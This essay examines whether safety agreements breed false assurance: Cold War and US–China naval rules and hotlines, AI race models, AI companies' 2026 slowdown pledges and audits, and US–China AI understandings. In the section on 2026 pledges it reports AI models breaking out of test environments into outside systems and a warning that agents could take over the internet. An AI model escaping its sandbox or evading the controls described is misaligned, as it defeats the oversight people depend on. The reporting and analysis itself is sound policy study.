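But the agreement may not have caused all of the drop in incidents. Redden and Saunders's *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (2012) notes that incidents also fell sharply in late 1968 and 1969, before any agreement, and then rose again in 1970. Relations were improving in the early 1970s, which probably made captains more careful anyway. The counts are also rough. Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of a book by the historian David Winkler, mentions just over 300 reportable incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese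 navies since 1972. At 40 a year, incidents with the Soviet navy alone would have reached that total in eight years, so either incidents kept falling or the two counts define them differently. Neither count includes encounters that ended safely, so they can't be used to tell whether the fleets met more often.

The evidence that complaints worked is better. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet forces of repeatedly breaking the rules around an American ship watching exercises in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how American officials considered postponing that year's review until a legal adviser argued that the review was the place to seek redress. The navy secretary, John Lehman, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment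 at these meetings, "those practices stopped". He added that the US Navy had changed the way its aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

Later in 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and the Soviet navy harassed American and Japanese ships at the recovery site. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) quotes the American commander in the Pacific, who recalled that he told the Soviets to "cut it out" and they did. These accounts come from American officials who had some stake in the agreement, but they describe specific conduct that ended after a specific complaint.

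The agreement works less well when a government wants to frighten the other side. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low over an American destroyer in the Baltic, and in November 2017 a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane over the Black Sea.

### The promises of 1972 and 1973

The two governments signed a much vaguer document, the Basic Principles of Relations, at the same Moscow summit in May 1972. They promised to do their utmost to avoid military confrontations and agreed that seeking "unilateral advantage" at each other's expense was inconsistent with this aim. In June 1973 they added an Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which committed them to consult urgently if a risk of nuclear conflict arose. Neither document provided for verification or penalties.

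That October, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and the superpowers sent weapons to opposite sides. On 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed that American and Soviet troops jointly enforce a ceasefire, and warned that he might otherwise have to consider acting alone. The American government responded that night by raising the alert level of its forces around the world, including its nuclear forces, without consulting Moscow. The crisis eased the next day, when the Soviet Union accepted a United Nations force that excluded troops from both superpowers.

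The promises did not prevent a confrontation, but it is much harder to show that they encouraged one. Soviet leaders knew of the attack a few days in advance and gave no clear warning, which many Americans considered a breach. Yet Egypt went to war mainly to recover territory it had lost in 1967. Détente may have contributed, because Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, concluded after the 1972 summit that Moscow would not push hard on his behalf. If so, the agreements made a third country more desperate rather than making the signatories feel safe. The American alert doesn't suggest that Washington was relying on Brezhnev to keep his promises. The two governments did hold some of the promised consultations, as Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, had flown to Moscow days before the alert to negotiate the first ceasefire.

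Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the war. Pedrozo says they had no serious incidents and partly credits the Incidents at Sea Agreement. This is only one crisis, but it suggests that captains could follow specific rules even while their leaders disregarded vague ones.

### The Chinese objection

American ships and aircraft regularly gather intelligence off the Chinese coast. The United States considers this lawful outside China's territorial waters, which extend 12 nautical miles from shore, but China sees it as a security threat. Zhou's *US and China should learn from the Cold War* describes two decades of talks in which the Americans asked Chinese ships to keep a safe distance and the Chinese replied, "You are safest when you stay away." In a statement after talks in August 2009, quoted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *End military surveillance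 missions, China tells U.S*, China said the way to resolve incidents was for the United States to reduce and eventually stop its surveillance.

One view is that safety rules make it easier for American forces to operate near China by reducing the uncertainty that restrains them. Redden and Saunders compare Chinese harassment to what the strategist Thomas Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which one side deters the other by making an accident more likely. Rules that made every encounter safe would remove that threat. International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022) reports a Chinese concern that very clear commitments would make American crews less restrained. Chinese experts also told its researchers that the rules mostly protect American forces, because Chinese forces seldom operate near the United States.

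Western analysts describe the objection in similar terms. In *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*, by Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow, which discusses Chinese writings on the subject, Hsiao concludes that Beijing expects safety mechanisms to make a larger American presence easier. Kurt Campbell, a former American deputy secretary of state, writes in *The U.S.-China Crisis Waiting to Happen* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) that Beijing sees a code of conduct as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for the United States. The title of Freeman and McFarland's *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026) sums up the Chinese position, but the phrase is their own and not a quotation from a Chinese official. The comparison slightly weakens the objection, since the evidence from seat-belt laws shows little sign that belts make people drive much more dangerously.

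The Americans reply that a pilot flying a few metres from another aircraft can misjudge the distance and cause an accident, whether or not the other aircraft should be there. One Chinese analyst made much the same point to International Crisis Group, saying that "humans have emotions and lose control". The risk of accidents is a good reason to have rules, but it does not address the claim that rules would bring more American patrols. If danger is what keeps the Americans away, as the Chinese argument holds, China has to keep some encounters dangerous for its own pilots too. Redden and Saunders quote a Chinese officer who openly accepted this, telling American counterparts that his side valued its people's safety but cared about "national security more".

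The Chinese objection is about risk compensation under rules that do protect people. Some American critics have nearly the opposite concern, which is false assurance. Pacific Forum (2022) argued that another hotline "would give false hope" of settling disputes quickly in a crisis. Both objections could be right if American commanders took more risks because of a hotline that China did not intend to answer.

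### The rules of 1998 and 2014

In January 1998 the United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up regular talks on safety at sea and in the air. Much of it came from the 1972 agreement, but it had no detailed rules of the road. The U.S. Naval Institute notes that it also left out the special signalling system that the American and Soviet navies had developed. The talks often turned into arguments about whether American surveillance belonged on the agenda.

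On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days. China released them after the United States wrote that it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death but did not apologise for the collision. Neither government insisted on settling who had caused it.

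The two governments added non-binding Rules of Behaviour in 2014. Under these rules, crews should keep a "safe distance", but what counts as safe depends on the circumstances. Pilots should follow the standard procedures only as far as their mission allows. Experts on both sides agree that the rules do not cover territorial waters, and the two governments disagree about where those are in the South China Sea. Pedrozo had already pointed out that any agreement between navies would not apply to other ships, such as the two cargo ships that tried to snag an American surveillance ship's cable in 2009 and then stopped in front of it.

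Some experts told International Crisis Group that these arrangements had made encounters more professional. Collision figures can't be used to confirm this, because Chinese and American forces had already gone more than thirteen years without a collision before the 2014 rules, and as of 2022 had gone fewer than eight years without one since. Near misses continued. A Chinese warship came within 41 metres of an American destroyer in 2018, and a Chinese fighter flew within ten feet of an American bomber in 2023.

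American officials have published several counts of dangerous encounters:

| Period | Number | What the officials counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to late 2018 | 18 | Unsafe or unprofessional encounters with Chinese forces in the Pacific |
| March to May 2020 | 9 | "Concerning incidents" involving aircraft |
| Two years to autumn 2023 | Nearly 300 | Risky intercepts of American, allied and partner aircraft |

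The last figure comes from a Pentagon briefing reported by the 315th Airlift Wing, a US Air Force unit. Danger in the air probably increased, but these counts cover different things and can't show by how much. They also don't include the number of safe encounters, so they can't show whether the average encounter became more or less dangerous.

Some evidence suggests that encounters became more common. In August 2014, before the two governments agreed the Rules of Behaviour, a Chinese spokesman was already complaining that American flights had become more frequent and were coming closer to the coast (CBS News' *China vows to respond to U.S. surveillance flights*). In April 2021 another spokesman said that American reconnaissance flights had risen by more than 40 per cent on a year earlier. But contacts between the two armed forces had fallen from 41 visits and exchanges in 2014 to fewer than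 20 a year under President Trump. If such contacts had emboldened the Americans, their flights should have decreased as the contacts declined. This is only a weak test of whether the rules encouraged the flights, because the rules stayed in force, but growing rivalry is a simpler explanation for the increase.

### Unanswered calls

The American and Chinese presidents have had a direct telephone link since 1998, and the two countries' defence ministries have had one since 2008. Freeman and McFarland describe what happened when American officials tried to reach China in a crisis, through these links or otherwise.

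| Crisis | American attempt | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| 1999, accidental American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Clinton calls President Jiang Zemin | Jiang refuses the call for several days |
| 2001, aircraft collision | The ambassador calls the foreign ministry | No answer for 12 hours |
| 2016, China seizes an underwater drone | The Americans radio the Chinese ship | The ship acknowledges the messages, then ignores them |
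| 2020, China fears an American attack | Defence officials use the defence link | China takes the call |
| 2022, Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | The defence secretary and the top general try their counterparts | They can't get through |
| 2023, the United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | The defence secretary asks to use the defence link | China refuses |

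Unanswered calls are the best documented of the three effects, though not all of them were hotline failures. In 2001 the ambassador was making an ordinary diplomatic call, and in 2016 nobody seems to have tried the defence link.

Some of the delay is bureaucratic. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* says arranging a call takes several stages, each with a 48-hour window for a response, and that Chinese officers are reluctant to talk without permission from political leaders. But silence can also be deliberate. The article quotes the Chinese scholar Wang Xue, who says China refuses calls "to demonstrate resolve and exert pressure".

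The success in 2020 is informative because China was the frightened side. That autumn, rumours spread in Beijing that President Trump would attack Chinese outposts in the South China Sea to help his re-election. American officials told their Chinese counterparts that no attack was coming, and a Chinese spokesman later publicly denied the rumours. The Jamestown Foundation infers that Beijing answers only when it fears escalation. If so, the unanswered calls are less alarming than they look, but one success is weak evidence for this pattern. Chinese leaders could also misjudge how close a crisis is to getting out of control.

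There is little sign that American commanders take risks on the assumption that someone will answer a hotline call, which would be a mistake. Officials in Washington have complained about unanswered calls for years. People might trust a new channel, such as the 2026 one for AI incidents, more than they should because it has no history of missed calls. Freeman and McFarland recommend a text-based hotline that would let a junior official confirm receipt of a message without having to reply to it.

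## AI companies' safety pledges

An AI company that moves faster than its rivals can win their customers and investors, but if its technology caused a catastrophe, everybody would suffer. Companies may therefore race even if they would all prefer to go more slowly. Since 2023 they have made several pledges to take more care. Critics fear that these pledges reassure the public without slowing companies down, and perhaps help them avoid laws that would.

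### Racing to be first

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of this problem, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. The level of care is also the chance that the team's AI turns out safe. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus care wins.

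Suppose two teams are competing to build AI. The leader is 0.2 ahead in skill, and each team values a safe AI built by its rival half as much as one of its own. The leader can stay ahead with a care level of 0.4, which gives its AI a 40 per cent chance of being safe. The follower could win only by dropping its own care below 0.2, and winning would then be worth less than 0.2 on average. Losing is worth 0.2, because it brings a 40 per cent chance of a safe AI that the follower values half as much, so the follower has no reason to cut more corners. If the leader took any more care, the follower would overtake it. The leader therefore accepts a 60 per cent risk of disaster, although both teams would be better off if both took full care.

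Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams, more hostility between them, and better information about who is ahead can each make a disaster more likely. The last finding complicates the case for companies being more open about their capabilities.

Nobody in the example is responding to a safety measure, so none of this is offsetting behaviour. But Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe showed in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that competitors can respond to better safety methods by moving faster. To see how, suppose the example also includes a new method that removes part of the danger at every level of care.

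| Share of the danger the method removes | Risk if the leader's care stayed at 0.4 | Leader's new level of care | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.40 | 60% |
| 10% | 54% | 0.29 | 64% |
| 25% | 45% | 0.20 | 60% |
| 50% | 30% | 0.20 | 40% |

The method makes a carelessly built AI less likely to cause disaster, so the follower is more tempted to cut corners and win. The leader must then take less care itself to stay ahead. A weak method increases the overall risk, but a strong one still reduces it, because the follower can't take less than no care and the leader doesn't need to go below 0.2. The result also depends on the race being close. If the leader were 0.6 ahead, it would take full care both without the method and with one that removed 10 per cent of the danger. Both teams know exactly how good the method is, so the extra risk comes from competition rather than false assurance.

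### The prize and the shared danger

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate two reasons AI companies race. One is the commercial prize for getting ahead, and the other is an externality, in that each company bears only part of the danger it creates. In the model, three companies divide their computing power between research, safety and customers while AI advances from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If they race, this advance takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, figures Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under a common rule that served the companies' joint interest, it would take 69 months and carry a 6 per cent risk.

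A company in the model accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger. The reduction it requires is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a head start improves a company's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. Gan sets *r* at 0.25 per cent, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half. The first term is then 0.75 per cent, three times the discount rate, because each company counts only a third of the danger it adds. The second term, the contest for the prize, is 7.5 per cent. A common rule would require only 0.25 per cent, since it counts all the danger and a delay for everyone leaves the odds of winning unchanged.

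The share of the risk attributed to the contest depends on which force one removes first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement a common rule would bring. But if each company must first count all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then accounts for only the remaining 39 per cent of the improvement. Gan repeated the exercise with a lower initial risk.

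| | Racing risk of 75% | Racing risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Contest's share of the gap, removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

These figures come from a scenario and aren't estimates of the real danger. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would put half their computing power into research, which means the model isn't evidence of how tempting the prize really is.

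Most of what the model describes happens before anyone signs a pledge. When Gan makes safety research more productive in the model, companies race faster, which offsets 26 to 34 per cent of the safety gain. On Evans's scale for road-safety measures, *f* would be about −0.3. Companies also race faster when safety research becomes less productive, because waiting then adds too little safety. Feeling safer is therefore not the only reason they speed up.

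One company's restraint does fairly little to reduce the risk. If a single company cut its research almost to nothing, its rivals would reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The risk would fall to 57 per cent, about a quarter as far as it would fall under a common rule. A more modest slowdown by one company could even make the others speed up if the prize were small compared with the rest of their business.

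### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They paired 338 participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice also increased the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

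The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no difference between the groups facing maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent. Participants' general attitude to risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either. This is mild evidence against risk compensation, which implies that people take less risk when the danger is greater.

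A rival's last move predicted behaviour much better. In the fullest versions of the analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 80 to 90 per cent higher when the rival had made an unsafe choice in the previous round.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind seemed more likely to choose the unsafe option, but this result was barely significant in one analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). It also applied only when both players had just chosen safely. Among players who had just chosen unsafely, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to do so again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, so the patterns should be tested again.

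The experiment involved no pledges and no shared danger, since the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. It still suggests that companies may respond to what they see their rivals do. If so, a pledge that others can check might be more useful than one they have to take on trust.

### How companies kept earlier pledges

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, including commitments to test models for dangers and protect them from theft. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 indicators and looked for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Apple scored 13 per cent and the average was 53 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights,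 the files that contain a trained model, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish anything. A firm might reasonably keep quiet about how it guards against spies, and some commitments made little sense for firms that don't develop large models. Nor does a high score show that the pledge made any difference, since the leading developers might have tested their models anyway. The government had created no mechanism to monitor compliance, so outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept its word or whether the pledge had changed its behavior.

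A second set of pledges followed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, 2025) marked twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in other dangerous industries. They scored between 8 and 35 per cent, and a company that copied the best parts of every framework would have scored 52 per cent. Most companies had set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and hadn't specified what capabilities would make them pause. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, graded companies' wider safety practices in December 2025 and gave none of them better than a C+.

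Companies can also change their pledges. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, partly because its competitors were pressing ahead. The race models predict roughly this when a promise binds only the company that makes it.

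The record shows that these pledges gave limited protection, but they created false assurance only if people believed in them. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create an illusion of significant action. None of the audits measured how many people were under that illusion.

### The slowdown pledges of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but didn't ask any company to slow down yet. The White House met the companies a week later and produced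 a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. It kept the text private, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), so outsiders couldn't judge how much protection the framework offered.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further and wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that a more capable group of AI agents with the same faults as those in the Hugging Face attack might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

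The AI companies promised much less than the headlines implied. Amodei proposed three steps but committed Anthropic only to the first, which was to give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. The second was coordination among companies in democratic countries, including limits on the rate of progress, and the third was coordination between governments. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that Altman also promised to admit outside evaluators. None of the four announced a maximum rate of progress or a date by which they would slow down.

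According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October. It now trains such models without live internet access, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Because the pause followed this incident, it is hard to credit the pause to the announcement eight days earlier. If the new controls made OpenAI willing to train more dangerous models, that would be offsetting behaviour, but there is no public evidence of it.

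On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding. It has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, and companies don't have to publish the audits.

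| Promise | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI admit evaluators | Whether the evaluators arrive and what they publish |
| Companies slow the pace | Very little, because nobody defined the pace |
| OpenAI pauses training | OpenAI's own account |
| Six companies accept outside audits | Whether they appoint an auditor, but not necessarily what it finds |

Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each company would gain as much from speed as before. The accord could still reduce the danger by making companies put more effort into safety. In the model, raising safety's share of computing power from 5 to 25 per cent cuts the risk from 75 to 54 per cent, even though companies also increase research from 50 to 75 per cent. The same safety effort under a common rule on speed would leave a risk of 4 per cent. The model does not cover how well the accord's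 auditors would work.

### What the evaluators could say

Anthropic followed through on its promise fairly quickly. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its results.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks later. It addressed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which anyone trying to enforce a slower pace would need to know. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That concern is sensible in a race, but the missing evidence leaves readers having to trust METR's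 judgment. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations, so even insiders may find it difficult to measure whether a developer is keeping to a speed limit.

The evaluators' independence is another problem. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic also admits that there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Company auditors have long been tempted to please the clients who pay them. Still, a published report that marks its gaps gives outsiders more information than the 2023 commitments did.

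### Objections to the companies' plan

Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the September announcements. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, warned that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the plan was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that suited the companies.

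Sacks's test is harder to apply than it looks, because a company's refusal to slow down first doesn't show whether it sincerely wants everyone to slow down. A company that slows down alone gives up its competitive position and, on Gan's figures, achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would, so even a sincere company could be expected to refuse. However, Altman said that OpenAI needn't wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before addressing safety, which makes the lack of any stated speed limit harder to excuse.

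Amodei argues that Anthropic can lead a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its good practices to compete for staff and customers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that this also encourages rivals to race towards more powerful AI, and that even Anthropic's safety practices are woefully inadequate. If he is right, copying them could make the whole industry look safer than it is.

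### Lulling

There is little sign that concern about AI fell after September, as one would expect if the pledges had lulled the public. In a Quinnipiac poll that month, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC published a poll on 8 October in which 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent said too slowly.

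These are single polls by different pollsters, so they can't show whether concern rose or fell. Even a clear rise would be hard to interpret, because the companies made their promises during a run of alarming incidents. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into outside systems during tests. On the day of the accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed warnings from their own staff months before the first break-ins. If such news raised support for regulation by 15 points and the pledges lowered it by 5, polls would show a 10-point rise, which would hide the pledges' effect.

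The September pledges were also an unusual form of reassurance. Governments usually present a treaty as good news, whereas Amodei announced his plan by warning of a possible takeover of the internet. His announcement may have affected people more like the descriptions of solar geoengineering that failed to weaken support for cutting emissions, perhaps because they frightened people. The White House accord was a more typical reassurance. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) quotes Trump praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

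It is even harder to tell whether the companies relaxed. OpenAI launched more independent AI products on the day its president signed the accord, but it must have been developing them long before. The ignored safety warnings also came before the slowdown pledges. Companies meet two of Hedlund's conditions for offsetting behaviour, a motive to take more risk and the freedom to do so, but they met both before they promised anything.

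### Crowding out

The companies had a reason to make safety pledges in September. Berkowitz notes that 51 days before the midterm elections, members of Congress were pleading with the Speaker of the House to stay in session and act on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. If so, the pledges were a form of pre-emptive self-regulation.

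If this was the aim, it had not worked by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by then. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. None is law, and the SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft, so the pledges could still weaken support for the bills before a vote.

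In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of development. A company that already pays for evaluators has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay as well, much as American chemical producers came to support international limits on ozone-depleting substances. This self-interest might influence which rules a company prefers, though it needn't make the law a bad one.

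Moral hazard also depends partly on whether compliance gives companies legal protection. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, Amodei argues that following an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should mostly be free to pass stricter rules. The 2026 pledges gave companies no such legal protection, though their audits might help in court as evidence of care.

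Crowding out is easier to see in the White House. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, and Basu says he treated the matter as settled. But Trump had resisted new AI rules well before the accord. The accord may have given him a better argument for doing nothing without changing what he would have done. His opposition also limits the possible damage, since a pledge can't crowd out much if a strict law was unlikely to pass anyway.

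The accord leaves room for a later law, and its outside evaluators resemble those in the SAFE AI Act. Companies that have already let in outside evaluators may find it awkward to argue that a legal requirement to do so would be unworkable. Even if Congress passed the act, most of its measures would not start for 18 months, so for some time outsiders will depend largely on evaluators the companies have chosen to let in.

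## The US–China understandings on AI

American AI executives often say they can't slow down much because of competition from China. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) notes that Dario Amodei mentioned the danger of Chinese companies pulling ahead even in his slowdown announcement. The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI and reached several understandings between November 2024 and November 2026. All of these are weak agreements, because none is a treaty and the published terms include no inspections or penalties.

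### What the two governments agreed

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States did not have to change its policy, because it had already committed to keeping a human "in the loop" in its 2022 nuclear strategy. China's agreement was more surprising, since China had declined to endorse similar wording two months earlier at a conference on military AI in Seoul. The statement did not mention software that might one day be used to warn a president that an attack is under way.

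Xi made a state visit to Washington in September 2026. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the governments agreed to hold an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. AI is seventh on the list of eight. The ministry also said the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". That is mildly encouraging, since China has long objected that safety rules make American patrols easier, but nobody has published any terms.

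The White House described the dialogue and the channel in almost the same words. However, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which President Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The English version of the Chinese list calls the technology AI throughout. The name hardly matters, but one government announced an agreement that the other government's list does not follow.

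Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the major achievements of Trump's trip (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

| Understanding | American account | Chinese account | Left open |
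|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use, November 2024 | Humans control the decision | The same | How either side could check |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | Risks and benefits of "SI" | Risks and benefits of AI | What it should produce |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | For "SI incidents" | For AI incidents | Which incidents count and who answers |
| Military memorandum, September 2026 | Faster work on crisis communication | To be concluded "as soon as possible" | Its terms and date |
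| Military decisions, November 2026 | A human takes part in any major operation | AI stays "under human control" | The wording, and whether China agreed to it |

### One promise, several wordings

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in three ways in one interview. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a single drone choosing a target. He then said AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", which covers much less. Later he said nobody should launch a major operation without human involvement. Under that last version, a general could approve an operation and then let software run it.

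He didn't define "major" or "involved". An invasion of Taiwan would obviously be major, but a cyberattack on a port or a swarm of forty drones might not be.

The Chinese account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), contains nothing about military decisions. It presents as Xi's own view that the two countries should prevent the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. The decisions it attributes to both sides are about carrying out the presidents' consensus and drawing up an action plan for the whole relationship. Xi had also called for human control of AI in Washington two months earlier, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Someone who read only the Chinese accounts would not know that Shenzhen had produced anything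 new on military AI.

Bessent may still be right about what Xi agreed to in the talks. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, the White House said that the presidents had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and confirmed a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* notes that Chinese statements affirmed neither. By September, China's own list did include a more softly worded point, that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. China's silence about military AI could therefore mean that it disagrees, or only that it hasn't settled on a wording.

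Even a promise that both sides kept might not provide much protection. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. Human crews were operating the batteries, but an advisory panel to the Pentagon later found that they had been trained to trust the software. People can also catch a machine's mistakes, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when he correctly decided that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Whether they do so depends on having the time, information and confidence to overrule the machine, and Bessent's description covers none of these. Outsiders could hardly check them either, because an officer who thinks hard before approving a strike leaves much the same record as one who approves it without thinking.

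### Has either government relaxed?

If the understandings had given either government false assurance, its officials would probably be watching the other country's AI less closely, spending less on defending against it or loosening export controls.

American officials don't sound reassured. In the same interview, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, and that he took "a very realistic point of view" of relations with China. Earlier in September, Trump had told reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins". These remarks suggest that both men expect the US lead in AI to be the country's main protection.

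It is harder to tell what Chinese leaders believe. Xi said in Washington that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI and "not guard against each other". A critic might call this an invitation to lower defences, but it may equally have been a complaint about export controls, the most obvious way the United States guards against China.

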